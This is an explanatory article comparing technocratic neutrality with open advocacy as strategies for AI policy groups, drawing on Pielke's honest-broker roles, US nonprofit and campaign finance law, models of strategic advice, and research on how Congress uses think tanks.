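# Technocratic neutrality versus open advocacy as a strategy for AI policy groups

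## What choice does an AI policy group face?

AI policy groups are organizations outside government that study how to govern artificial intelligence and try to influence laws about it. They include research institutes, lobbying groups, and groups set up to spend money on elections. They disagree about how to win influence. Technocratic neutrality means offering technical analysis to any official without backing a party or candidate, and often without campaigning for a bill. Open advocacy means campaigning in public for chosen policies, which may include backing candidates or a party. Most of the evidence about the two strategies, and most of the money behind them, comes from the United States.

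A hypothetical US Senate bill on frontier AI would require some developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build at great cost. Because the frontier moves as models improve, lawmakers often define it by something measurable, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, and this bill would apply to developers above such a threshold. Researchers at a policy group read the bill and think it is sound, but all its supporters in Congress belong to one party, and its sponsor is up for re-election.

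The group could brief on the bill. Its staff would explain to any office that asked, in either party, which companies the threshold would catch and what the reporting rule would cost them, and would let the official decide whether to support it. The group could instead endorse the bill by telling Congress and the public that it should pass. Or it could campaign for the sponsor, reasoning that a good bill needs its author in the Senate. The researchers' technical judgment is the same in every case, but the choice affects who comes to see the group as an opponent. A briefing may offend nobody. An endorsement will annoy companies that dislike the bill and perhaps the party that opposes it, and a campaign is certain to antagonize the sponsor's rival.

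Now suppose the bill also contains a preemption clause, under which the federal law would displace state AI laws. Congress can replace those laws with a federal standard, or remove them and put little in their place. The group's engineers can estimate how many models a federal rule would cover, but they can't determine from their expertise how much authority the states should keep. If the group endorses the whole bill, it takes a position on that question too, whereas in a briefing it can describe the clause without taking one.

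### Arguing for a policy and taking a side

An AI policy group has to decide how hard to argue for a policy and whether to take sides between parties or candidates. These are separate choices, so a single scale from quiet expert to party loyalist can't describe both. For example, one group can campaign loudly for a law without ever mentioning an election, while another writes dry, careful papers and gives them only to one party's officials.

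| | Takes no side between parties or candidates | Takes a side |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly supplies analysis** | Neutral adviser | Party-aligned think tank |
| **Mainly campaigns** | Nonpartisan campaigner | Electoral group |

A neutral adviser answers questions and publishes analysis for anyone who wants it. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for government, comes close. A nonpartisan campaigner presses for particular laws but stays out of elections, as ControlAI has mostly done in its campaign on the risk of human extinction. A party-aligned think tank does policy research mainly for one party's officials, as the Center for American Progress does for Democrats and the America First Policy Institute does for Republicans. An electoral group works to elect or defeat candidates. One example is Leading the Future, a committee funded by AI investors and executives.

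Groups may call themselves nonpartisan, bipartisan or neutral, and these words mean different things. A nonpartisan group supports no party or candidate, though it may hold strong views about policy. A bipartisan group works with, or has the support of, members of both major parties. If the group in the example endorses the bill, it remains nonpartisan, but its coalition on this bill is not bipartisan, since nobody from the other party has joined. A committee that funds a Democrat in one district and a Republican in the next is bipartisan but not nonpartisan, because it supports candidates. "Neutral" is the most demanding of the three terms. A neutral group supports no party or candidate and also offers the same analysis to everyone, whether or not they will like what it implies.

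Few groups fit exactly into one cell of the grid. A paper that recommends a single amendment is still quietly arguing for a policy. The bipartisan committee just described supports some candidates over others but doesn't favor a party. Other people can also come to place a group in a different cell even if its conduct stays the same. The researchers in the example judged only the text of the bill, but an official who opposes it may see their endorsement as help for the other side.

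This is harder in the United States, where helping one major party usually hurts the other and officials can quickly classify outsiders as friends or opponents. In a parliament where several parties form shifting coalitions, a group may find allies for a bill in both governing and opposition parties. American findings about neutrality may therefore not apply well to such countries.

### The honest broker and the advocate

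In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke Jr., then at the University of Colorado, Boulder, named four roles that experts can take when dealing with policymakers. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2012), the first chapter in the book's online edition, illustrates them with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat dinner. According to a reviewer's summary in American Scientist, the pure scientist might describe a healthy diet, while the science arbiter acts like a hotel concierge, ready to answer whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor toward a favorite restaurant, and the honest broker gives information about all the restaurants.

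Issue advocates and honest brokers differ in what they do to the list of options. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a newsletter post restating the scheme, Pielke writes that an issue advocate wants to reduce the scope of choice, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker wants to clarify that scope and sometimes to widen it, including by inventing new options.

On the frontier AI bill, a pure scientist would publish a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities and leave Congress to find it. A science arbiter would answer a Senate aide who asks whether the threshold exempts university laboratories. An issue advocate would urge a vote for the bill. An honest broker would compare the bill with a narrower reporting rule, a law on liability for harm, continued state regulation and no new law, and explain the likely effects of each. Technocratic neutrality includes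 both the science arbiter and the honest broker, but the arbiter answers only the question asked. An aide who asks a narrow question gets a good answer but may never learn that a different question would have been more useful.

AI safety groups have particular difficulty acting as honest brokers. *Devaluing Science*, a review in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as having no stake or stated interest in the outcome. People who founded a group because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe do have a stake, and their donors gave money for the same reason. These groups can still describe the options fairly, but they cannot honestly claim to be indifferent among them.

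Pielke thinks a single person can rarely act as an honest broker in a heated dispute, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He recommends committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, likewise describes honest brokers as more often organizations than people. But a committee corrects for bias only if its members have different biases. A small institute whose staff all came to AI policy with the same worry has less protection against bias than a national academy's panel.

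Pielke also warns against a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who hides advocacy behind a pretense of pure science or science arbitration. The group in the example would be a stealth advocate if it published a "neutral" briefing that listed only the facts in the bill's favor, even if they were all true. Openly endorsing the bill would avoid that fault. Pielke calls open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, and he accepts that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary because rival advocates together already cover the available choices. But in the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) cautions that issue advocacy threatens to crowd out the other roles, and that politics will overshadow science if experts simply map their findings onto existing political camps.

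Pielke's scheme describes ideal types and doesn't measure which role changes more laws. It is also coarser than the grid in one respect, because Pielke counts advocating for "candidates, policies or even directions of travel" as the same activity. The group that endorses the bill and the group that campaigns for its sponsor are therefore both issue advocates, although American law treats them very differently.

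### What the law permits

The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* lists about thirty kinds of tax-exempt organization. The two that matter most to policy groups are the 501(c)(3), a charity, and the 501(c)(4), a social welfare nonprofit. According to a comparison chart from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income as charitable contributions, and in return the group must limit its lobbying and stay out of elections. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible as charitable contributions, but the group may lobby freely and do a limited amount of election work.

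The IRS considers an organization to be lobbying when it contacts legislators, or urges the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation, or when it advocates a bill's adoption or rejection. Educational meetings and materials on public policy do not count, and neither do attempts to influence executive agencies or courts. A 501(c)(3) can therefore give legislators an educational briefing on the frontier AI bill without lobbying, but endorsing the bill would count as lobbying. If a federal agency considered the same reporting rule as a regulation, the group could support it without using any of its lobbying allowance.

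That allowance comes in two versions. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which the IRS judges case by case, considering both the money spent and the hours worked by paid staff and volunteers. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, this limit starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a group spends on its charitable purposes, falls by steps to 5 percent of spending above $1.5 million, and is capped at $1 million. The limit is proportionally tighter for large charities. One with a $5 million budget may spend $400,000 on lobbying, or 8 percent, while one with $50 million may spend $1 million, or 2 percent. A charity that exceeds the limit in one year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it risks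 its exemption only if its lobbying is excessive over four years. A small research institute that wants to endorse a bill or two has a good deal of room under the law and may never use all of it.

The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes the ban on supporting or opposing candidates as absolute. The ban covers statements as well as money. A group may still run voter registration drives and publish voter guides if it does so without favoring anyone.

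A 501(c)(4) may make lobbying its primary activity if the legislation is relevant to its purposes. It may also take part in election campaigns as long as this is not its primary activity, though the IRS notes that it may owe tax on the spending. A charity that loses its status for excessive lobbying cannot later become a 501(c)(4), so a group that expects to fight for bills does better to set up a 501(c)(4) from the start. Some groups keep both a charity and a 501(c)(4).

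A group whose main business is elections usually uses a super PAC, a political committee that spends independently of candidates. Super PACs emerged from two court decisions in 2010. *AO 2010-11* (2010), from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign money, explains that the Supreme Court had ruled that corporations could spend without limit on independent election messages, and an appeals court had then ruled that individuals could give without limit to committees that only spend independently. The FEC concluded that corporations and unions could also give these committees unlimited sums. Under the rules in the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, the committee may not give a federal candidate money, goods or services, or coordinate its communications with the campaign. It must report its donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal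 Elections* notes that the original source of the money can stay hidden.

The distance has shrunk in one area. Texas Majority PAC, a political committee, asked the FEC whether paying vendors to canvass voters would count as coordinated spending. According to CREW (Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington), a watchdog group that sued to have the FEC's answer set aside, *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) exempted canvassing that outside groups, including super PACs, coordinate with candidates.

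### Nonpartisan in law, partisan in reputation

A charity can obey all of these rules and still be far from neutral. In *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), which works through 21 hypothetical situations, the IRS confirms that a 501(c)(3) may take positions on public issues, including issues that divide the candidates in an election. Its leaders may also endorse candidates as individuals. In one situation, a hospital's chief executive appears by name and title in a candidate's newspaper advertisement. The hospital has done nothing wrong because the candidate paid for the space and the endorsement was personal. But a university breaks the rule if its president endorses a candidate in his column in the alumni newsletter, even if he pays for the column himself.

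The IRS decides closer cases by context. Shortly before a primary, a university may buy newspaper advertisements that ask readers to tell a named senator to vote for a pending education bill. The IRS allows this because the Senate is about to vote, the advertisements do not mention the election, and education has not become an issue between the candidates. A school-funding group that runs a radio spot ending "Tell Governor E what you think about our under-funded schools" violates the ban, since no vote is near and the governor's opponent has made school funding a campaign theme. A speaker can also violate the ban without naming a candidate or party. The IRS faults the director of a development charity who tells a dinner audience to use their power at the polls to get mass transit, a month before an election in which the candidates disagree about it.

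What AI policy groups can legally do depends partly on what candidates choose to argue about. A charity's advertisement about an AI bill carries little risk while AI is absent from campaigns, but the same advertisement may count as intervening in the election if it runs close to polling day and two candidates are fighting over AI.

None of these tests requires a group to serve both parties. A think tank may keep its exemption even if it sends its papers only to one party's offices, hires only that party's former aides and has a president who endorses the party's candidates outside work. The researchers who like the frontier AI bill could lawfully spend part of their lobbying allowance on an advertisement, days before the vote, urging readers to press an opposing senator to change his mind, but the senator's staff would be unlikely to ask them for neutral advice soon afterwards.

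## Why would a policymaker listen to a neutral adviser?

A legislator voting on the frontier AI bill can check some of what advisers tell her. For example, her staff can confirm from the text that the threshold exempts university laboratories. But nobody can confirm before the vote that the bill would make a catastrophe less likely, so she has to decide which advisers to trust on that question. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which an adviser may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A fact the legislator can confirm is equally useful to her whoever supplies it, though a biased adviser may leave out other facts. The adviser's goals matter more when she has to rely on its judgment alone.

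### How different goals limit advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the simplest case. An adviser knows something that a listener does not and sends the listener a message. The listener acts on it, and the action affects them both. The listener knows what the adviser wants and interprets the message accordingly. If their goals are identical, the adviser can tell the truth and the listener can believe it. If the adviser wants a yes vote whatever the facts are, it will always recommend one, and the listener learns nothing from the recommendation. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls an outcome "babbling" when the adviser's message is unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores it. Babbling is always possible, even between people who want the same thing.

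Most advisers fall in between, and one of Wolitzky's examples adapts easily to AI rules. Suppose the right strictness for a reporting rule is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 on some scale. The legislator wants to match it exactly, while a policy group wants the rule to be 3/16 stricter. If she believed every report, the group would sometimes lie. When the right level is 0, an honest report would leave the rule 3/16 below what the group wants, but a false report of 1/4 would leave it only 1/16 above. She can anticipate this, so she can't simply believe the group's figure. The group may still be able to tell her whether the right level is in the lower or upper half of the scale, depending on how likely she thinks each level is.

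Crawford and Sobel show that on a continuous scale, too, the adviser in effect reports only a range. In the version Wolitzky works through, the scale runs from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the outcome it wants. Each range is then wider than the one below it by four times the gap between the adviser's goal and the legislator's. With a gap of 0.05, the adviser can convey at most three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. With a gap of 0.1, it can convey at most two, divided at 0.3. Once the gap reaches 0.25, a single range covers the whole scale and the legislator learns nothing.

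The ranges are narrowest at the lenient end, so a group that wants strict rules can be fairly precise when it says that little regulation is needed, but has to be vague when it calls for a lot. Its bias does not get it stricter rules on average, because the legislator has already allowed for it. The bias only makes the group's advice less precise, and in this version of the model both sides would be better off if more information got through. A group therefore has a selfish reason to want goals close to the legislator's, and to want her to know that they are close.

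In this model, an adviser's usefulness to a listener depends on how close their goals are, so neutrality has no special value. A legislator who favors very strict rules may learn more from a pro-regulation group than from an adviser in the middle. The middle position makes more sense for a technocratic group, which briefs offices with many different goals.

An adviser with a fixed goal can also give useful advice about which option is better. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller wants a buyer to take either of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe that report, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a group that wants Congress to pass some AI law could give credible advice about which of two bills is better, even if its opinion on whether to pass either is worth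 little. But Wolitzky questions how robust the result is. If the group even slightly prefers one bill, that preference may determine what it says.

### A numerical example

Yes-or-no recommendations make the effect of bias easier to see. In an example with invented figures, a legislator thinks a bill has a 50 percent chance of being good, meaning that she would support it if she understood it fully. A neutral adviser endorses 90 percent of good bills and 10 percent of bad ones. A pro-regulation group endorses 95 percent of good bills and 60 percent of bad ones. Each opposes every bill it does not endorse.

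| | Endorses good bills | Endorses bad bills | Chance the bill is good, after endorsement | Chance the bill is good, after opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral adviser** | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| **Pro-regulation group** | 95% | 60% | about 61% | about 11% |

The last two columns come from counting outcomes across 200 hypothetical bills, half of them good. The neutral adviser endorses 90 good bills and 10 bad ones, so 90 percent of the bills it endorses are good. The pro-regulation group endorses 95 good bills and 60 bad ones, so about 61 percent are good. The group recognizes good bills a little more reliably than the neutral adviser does, but its endorsement raises the legislator's estimate that a bill is good only slightly, from 50 percent to about 61 percent. She would vote correctly on 180 of the 200 bills if she always followed the neutral adviser, and on 135 if she always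 followed the group.

The policymaker also has to know whether an adviser is neutral. If she thinks a group is equally likely to be neutral or pro-regulation, its endorsement raises the chance to only about 73 percent. A neutral group then loses much of its influence even if its analysis contains no mistakes. Experiments on trust would need to test whether people discount experts in this way, but a neutral group has reason to protect its reputation for neutrality as well as to remain neutral.

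### When a biased adviser is worth more

The pro-regulation group's opposition is much more informative than its support. The group opposes only 45 of the 200 bills, and 40 of those are bad, so its opposition lowers the chance that a bill is good from 50 percent to about 11 percent, almost as far as the neutral adviser's opposition would. Because the group likes regulation, it rarely opposes a bill that regulates unless something is wrong with it.

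Calvert (1985) developed this idea into a general argument about political advice in *The value of biased information*, showing that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advisers who lean one way, even when their advice is no easier to obtain and she does not value the bias itself. The neutral adviser in the table is slightly better at warning of bad bills, but two changes to the example reverse that. Suppose the legislator already thinks a bill is 90 percent likely to be good, and the group is so keen on regulation that it endorses 99 percent of good bills and 60 percent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 such bills, 900 are good. The neutral adviser opposes 90 good bills and 90 bad ones, so when it opposes a bill, she thinks the bill is 50 percent likely to be good and cannot decide. The group opposes 9 good bills and 40 bad ones, so its opposition lowers her estimate to about 18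 percent, and she votes no.

The neutral adviser flags more of the bad bills, but it also flags so many good ones that a legislator inclined to vote yes has little reason to act on its warnings. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. He argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm when a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot. He considers such warnings especially important to leaders who must answer for their mistakes.

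An AI safety group may have more influence when it opposes a badly drafted safety bill than when it supports a good one. The extra influence would come from the legislator knowing that the group usually favors such bills, so a group that hid its leaning would lose that influence. The group also can't use it often, because its opposition is persuasive only if it is rare. It will support most safety bills, and the legislator will discount that support.

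### Helping legislators who already agree

Legislators may lack time more than information. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) treat lobbying as free labor for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. A member of Congress cares about several issues but has too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who specializes in one of them supplies research, drafts speeches, counts likely votes and advises on procedure, so the legislator gets further with a cause she already supports. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies. If they were mainly trying to change minds or buy votes, that would be a poor use of their time.

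Hall and Deardorff compare a lobbyist's help to a matching grant, in which the recipient has to contribute something too. If a lobbyist only hands over material for a speech that a legislator was going to give anyway, the legislator may spend much of the time saved on other issues. But if the lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, the legislator may have an aide drop other work to develop it with the lobbyist. Her office then does more on the issue they share and less on something else. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, avoid opponents and seldom approach the uncommitted. They also expect lobbyists to favor committee leaders and majority-party members, who can get more done with the same help.

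A lobbyist who shares a legislator's goals also has every reason to be honest and give her the best information available, as an adviser with identical goals does in Crawford and Sobel's model. Hall and Deardorff add that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress, and that legislators can usually find out what a group wants from its past testimony, reports and press releases.

This theory partly favors research groups. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators regularly give access to groups such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, though few such groups have a political action committee (PAC) to fund candidates. Their access would be hard to explain as a reward for campaign money, but an overworked office has an obvious use for good research. Researchers have tried to measure separately how much Congress actually draws on think tanks.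 Hall and Deardorff built their theory to fit earlier findings and left most of its predictions for others to test.

Groups that advocate openly expect to get access from like-minded legislators, and with those legislators a neutral adviser is at a disadvantage. It can brief the sponsor of a frontier AI bill, but it won't help her plan how to win a committee vote, because that would mean working against the other side. An allied group can do both, but its influence depends on its allies' position. If their party loses control of the chamber, the same hours of work will achieve less, while a neutral group may already know the new committee chair's staff.

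### Two opposed advocates

A legislator can also listen to advocates who disagree with each other. Wolitzky describes a simple case where two advisers both know the truth and both consider the same outcome the worst. The legislator tells them she will choose that outcome if their reports differ, so neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. A safety group and an industry association might both report honestly on a bill if each feared its collapse more than any other outcome. Wolitzky warns that assuming a shared worst outcome is not necessarily realistic, and advocates often fear opposite things.

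Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, make a case for opposed advocates that doesn't depend on a common fear. They ask who will look for evidence. Evidence in their model is verifiable, unlike cheap talk, but finding it takes effort that the decision maker can't observe, and she can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows. There may be evidence for moving policy in one direction and evidence for moving it in the other. If investigators find both, the two cancel out and policy stays where it is.

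Suppose a search for evidence in favor of stricter AI rules has a 40 percent chance of success, and so does a search for evidence in favor of looser ones. A single neutral investigator earns a reward if the findings change the rules. If he searches on one side only, his chance of a reward is 40 percent. If he searches on both sides, his chance is 48 percent, because he gets the reward only when exactly one search succeeds. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the rules don't change. The second search is as much work as the first but adds only 8 percentage points. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, the second would add nothing.

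Now suppose that one advocate earns the reward if the rules become stricter and another earns it if they become looser. Each wins by finding evidence when the other finds none. If both search, each has a 24 percent chance of winning, while an advocate who doesn't search has no chance. For the same reward, searching is therefore worth three times as much to an advocate as the second search was to the neutral investigator, so two advocates may investigate both sides when one investigator would stop after searching one side.

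One reply is that the decision maker should pay for information directly, whatever decision it leads to. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory to such contracts and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. But a policy institute differs from a hired investigator, because donors fund it and its researchers may care about getting the answer right. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument applies more strongly to an institute whose donors judge it by how many laws it has changed.

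An advocate may also withhold evidence that hurts its own cause. The legislator then depends on the rival to find it, which takes money and expertise. If only AI developers can afford engineers to test models, she may learn much more about what a rule would cost than about what it would prevent. A neutral institute that investigated both sides, even imperfectly, could be more useful to her than the competing advocates.

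### Votes, money and public pressure

In the models of advice, an adviser can change only what a legislator believes, and in Hall and Deardorff's basic model, a lobbyist can change only how much work a legislator gets done. None of these models explains why a legislator would vote for a bill that she thinks is good but that might make her lose the next election.

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position when she has no strong view, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Pressure from voters can have wider effects. In their example, an American Lung Association campaign makes parents in a district care more about air pollution. A legislator who already favored clean air rules would work harder for them, a strong opponent might keep his position but do less to advance it, and one near the middle might switch sides.

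Hall and Deardorff are more doubtful about campaign contributions. The evidence that PACs buy votes was mixed, and one study they cite implied that farm groups had won votes on the 1985 farm bill with only about $180 in additional contributions. They suspect that contributions mostly signal shared goals and help a group get a meeting with its allies. But they were writing four years before the court decisions that led to super PACs, so their evidence about small, capped gifts is little help in judging the influence of a committee that can spend millions of dollars for or against a candidate.

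A neutral adviser may persuade a legislator that a frontier AI bill is sound, but it can't rally voters behind her or pay for an advertisement defending her vote.

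## What does research on think tanks say about neutrality?

The models of advice predict when a legislator should trust an adviser, but they can't show whom Congress listens to in practice. Most of the evidence on that concerns think tanks, which produce policy research and try to get officials to use it. Researchers have measured think tanks' success by their credibility, visibility and influence, which are easy to confuse. Credibility is how far people trust a think tank's work, visibility is how often the think tank appears in newspapers, speeches and hearings, and influence is how much it changes what officials decide. A report can get wide press coverage without changing a vote, and an analyst little known outside a committee can persuade its staff to rewrite a clause. Influence is the hardest to observe, so researchers often ask people which think tanks seem influential, or treat citations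 as a rough sign of it.

### Credibility and prominence

*Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (Rich 2004) opens with two tributes from politicians. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson praised the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, for its "painstaking research" and "objective writing." In 1994, Newt Gingrich, soon to be the Republican Speaker of the House, praised the conservative Heritage Foundation for its impact in "the war of ideas." Both men considered the think tank they praised influential, but only Johnson attributed that influence to neutral research.

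Rich surveyed congressional staff and journalists, and his 1997 ratings measure think tanks' influence, credibility and ideology separately. He also drew on 135 interviews with people at think tanks, in policymaking and at organizations that fund policy research. Rich concluded that the known leanings of many think tanks, especially newer ones that promoted themselves aggressively, had damaged the credibility of experts in general with public officials. If he is right, an AI policy group that takes sides harms the credibility of neutral groups as well as its own, because officials start to treat neutral groups' analysis as advocacy too.

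In *War of Ideas*, Rich (2005) traces the newer kind of think tank to the Heritage Foundation, which began in 1973. The number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by 2000. More than half of the new ones were identifiably ideological, and two-thirds of those were conservative.

This openly ideological model brought Heritage a lot of attention. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Study Finds Conservative Think Tanks Prevalent in 1997* (1998) gives it 1,813 media citations in the year of Rich's ratings, second only to Brookings with 2,296. Those figures measure visibility and can't show whether readers believed what they read. Not every newsroom treated Brookings as the natural authority, either. Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy* reports that when Rich and Kent Weaver compared six newspapers, Brookings was the most cited think tank in five but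 came fifth in the conservative Washington Times.

An openly ideological think tank still presents itself as a source of expertise. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz's *Think Tanks in America* (2012), summarized in Bland's *Predators and Principles* (2020), offers an explanation of how it can do both. Medvetz places think tanks between academia, politics, business and the media. They build relationships in all four fields, and he thinks they do best in the center, with some skill in each. A think tank can cite scholarship when it testifies, hire former officials who know how a committee works, raise money from companies and write for newspapers. Each connection gives it some authority that it would lack if it belonged wholly to another field.

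On this view, neutrality is only one source of authority, and a group can rely too heavily on any one source. An AI institute that published only technical papers would be much like a university department, and Congress might find its work hard to use. An institute that relied entirely on allies in one party would be hard to distinguish from a lobbying firm.

### Whom congressional staff trust

The Public Affairs Council, an association for public affairs professionals, surveyed 173 congressional staffers and federal employees in 2019. Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* reports the share who trusted political information from each source.

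| Source | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress | 90% |
| Congressional Research Service | 88% |
| Federal agencies | 86% |
| Trade associations | about 80% |
| Think tanks | 79% |
| Lobbyists | 61% |
| Individual businesses | 59% |

The two most trusted bodies in the table do nonpartisan research for Congress, which supports the case for technocratic neutrality. But respondents trusted trade associations, which openly represent an industry, about as much as think tanks. This may be because respondents know what an association wants and can allow for it, as the legislator does in the theory of biased advice, or because associations know their industries well. The figure for think tanks covers every kind of think tank, so it can't show whether staff trust RAND more than Heritage.

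Staff also need to find advice quickly. In a survey of congressional staff described in *Washington's Media Maze* (Issues in Science and Technology), about 65 percent said they would turn to think tanks and academic experts if they had a couple of days to find information. If they needed it within two hours, they overwhelmingly preferred news sites and internet searches, and only about 10 percent mentioned an academic expert.

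People outside government know much less about think tanks than insiders do, and trust them much less. In Cast From Clay's *New research*, only 9 percent of 1,217 American adults could name a think tank. In figures from 2018 that Bland cites, 64 percent of people who worked in politics, policy or government trusted think tanks, compared with 28 percent of people who were interested in politics but didn't work in it. Even so, 71 percent of the insiders agreed that think tanks serve the interests of the elite. In a later poll reported by Responsible Statecraft (2022), 48 percent of Americans considered think tank and public policy experts valuable to society, compared with 79 percent for scientists and engineers. An AI group that campaigns in public may therefore do better to have its engineers speak for it than its policy staff.

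### Guidance and support

Legislators use experts for different purposes, and the best source may depend on the purpose. Rich (2001), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media*, studied how often 66 think tanks appeared in congressional testimony and three national newspapers between 1991 and 1995. Think tanks with no identifiable ideology were somewhat more visible, as were those based in Washington. Credible think tanks also received more attention, and more substantive attention, than ideological ones that focused on marketing.

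Rich also found that congressional staff and journalists slightly favored credible, less ideological think tanks when they wanted guidance on an issue, but relied more on ideological ones when they wanted to build support for an idea in a staged hearing or on an editorial page.

Lerner (2018), in *Getting the message across*, a study in *Public Choice*, found a similar division within Congress. He developed a new measure of think tanks' ideology and compared it with how often members of Congress cited them in floor speeches and called them to testify. Members cited more extreme think tanks more often in speeches but called more moderate ones more often as witnesses. Members usually give floor speeches to defend positions they already hold, whereas they at least sometimes use hearings to learn something. Whether ideological commitment seems to increase a think tank's influence therefore depends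 on whether one counts speeches or testimony.

Patashnik and Peck (2014), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?*, asked 162 policy analysts in the Washington area how congressional leaders use experts. Eighty-four percent said leaders usually know how they want to address a problem and use experts to add legitimacy to positions they would have taken anyway. Only 4 percent said leaders often don't know what to do and look to experts for the most effective course.

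Patashnik and Peck also asked respondents to imagine that a prestigious journal had published a study showing that a federal transportation program was highly cost-ineffective. Forty-six percent were at least somewhat confident that the chairs of the relevant committees would become aware of the study, but only 4 percent were as confident that Congress would seriously attempt to replace the program. These are analysts' opinions of Congress, and legislators might judge themselves more favorably. About three-quarters of the analysts described themselves as liberal to some degree, and only 36 percent of those invited took part. Even so, the gap between the two answers suggests that research can get legislators' attention without influencing policy.

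Patashnik and Peck held a focus group with six senior analysts from Congress's nonpartisan research agencies. One said their work had "the most influence in micro, technical areas where there are no entrenched views." For the frontier AI bill, that would mean more influence over how to define the computation threshold than over preemption, if the parties had already taken positions on preemption. Another analyst preferred "objective" to "neutral," because "neutral" implies that analysts never draw conclusions, and they draw them all the time. A technocratic group can likewise tell Congress that a threshold is badly defined without giving up its independence from both parties.

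### The growth of party-aligned think tanks

Congress has come to rely less on its support agencies, which are its own neutral advisers, and more on party-aligned think tanks. The political scientist E. J. Fagan describes this change in LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*. He studied the six party-aligned think tanks that spend the most: Heritage, the American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute on the right, and the Center for American Progress, New America and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities on the left.

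All six think tanks have grown rapidly since 2001. Together, the three conservative ones came to have a larger budget than the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office (which estimates what bills would cost) combined. Those two agencies slowly shrank over the same period. The three progressive think tanks were tiny in the early 2000s and grew to spend more than $100 million between them.

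Fagan measured think tanks' presence in Congress by the number of witnesses they supplied per hearing. He compared this with the number from the two agencies and from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress closed it in 1995. The two trends moved in opposite directions. When Congress cut the agencies' budgets in the mid-1990s, the number of think tank witnesses rose sharply. It then fell back and settled at a new level, before rising again in the mid-2000s as the agencies faced further cuts. This count per hearing could also rise if committees called more witnesses of every kind.

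Fagan found that party-aligned think tanks gave a larger share of testimony on issues where the parties disagreed more. This is compatible with Lerner's finding, because moderate think tanks may still testify more often overall.

Fagan argues that Congress turned to party-aligned think tanks as it weakened its own sources of analysis, and that this made consensus harder to reach. The timing fits, but Republicans also took control of Congress in 1995, and the new majority may have cut the existing agencies' budgets and invited its own experts because it distrusted those agencies. In that case, a better-funded Congressional Research Service would not have kept the party-aligned witnesses out. The comparison between issues also leaves the direction of cause unclear, since committees may call partisan experts because an issue is polarized, or the experts may help to polarize it.

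### Who cites whom

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a working paper by Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), traces how policy research moves between organizations. It links about 2 million documents, published between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations, to nearly a million citations of scientific publications. It classifies 72 think tanks as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological, based on their positions on bills in Congress, membership in a conservative network of state think tanks, and the wording of their mission statements. "Non-ideological" here means that a think tank has no clear leaning in its record or stated mission, although its staff may have strong views.

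Think tanks were the most common source of the documents with scientific references that government organizations cited, and they supplied close to 58 percent of those cited in Congress. Cited documents without scientific references usually came from other government organizations.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether committees changed their sources when the majority party changed. For each kind of think tank, they estimated the chance that a committee document cited at least one, controlling for policy area and trends over time. Converting their estimates into odds gives the following differences between Democratic and Republican control.

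| Type of think tank | Odds of a citation in the House under Democrats | Odds of a citation in the Senate under Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-leaning** | about 51% higher | about 38% higher |
| **Non-ideological** | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| **Right-leaning** | about 20% lower | no clear difference |

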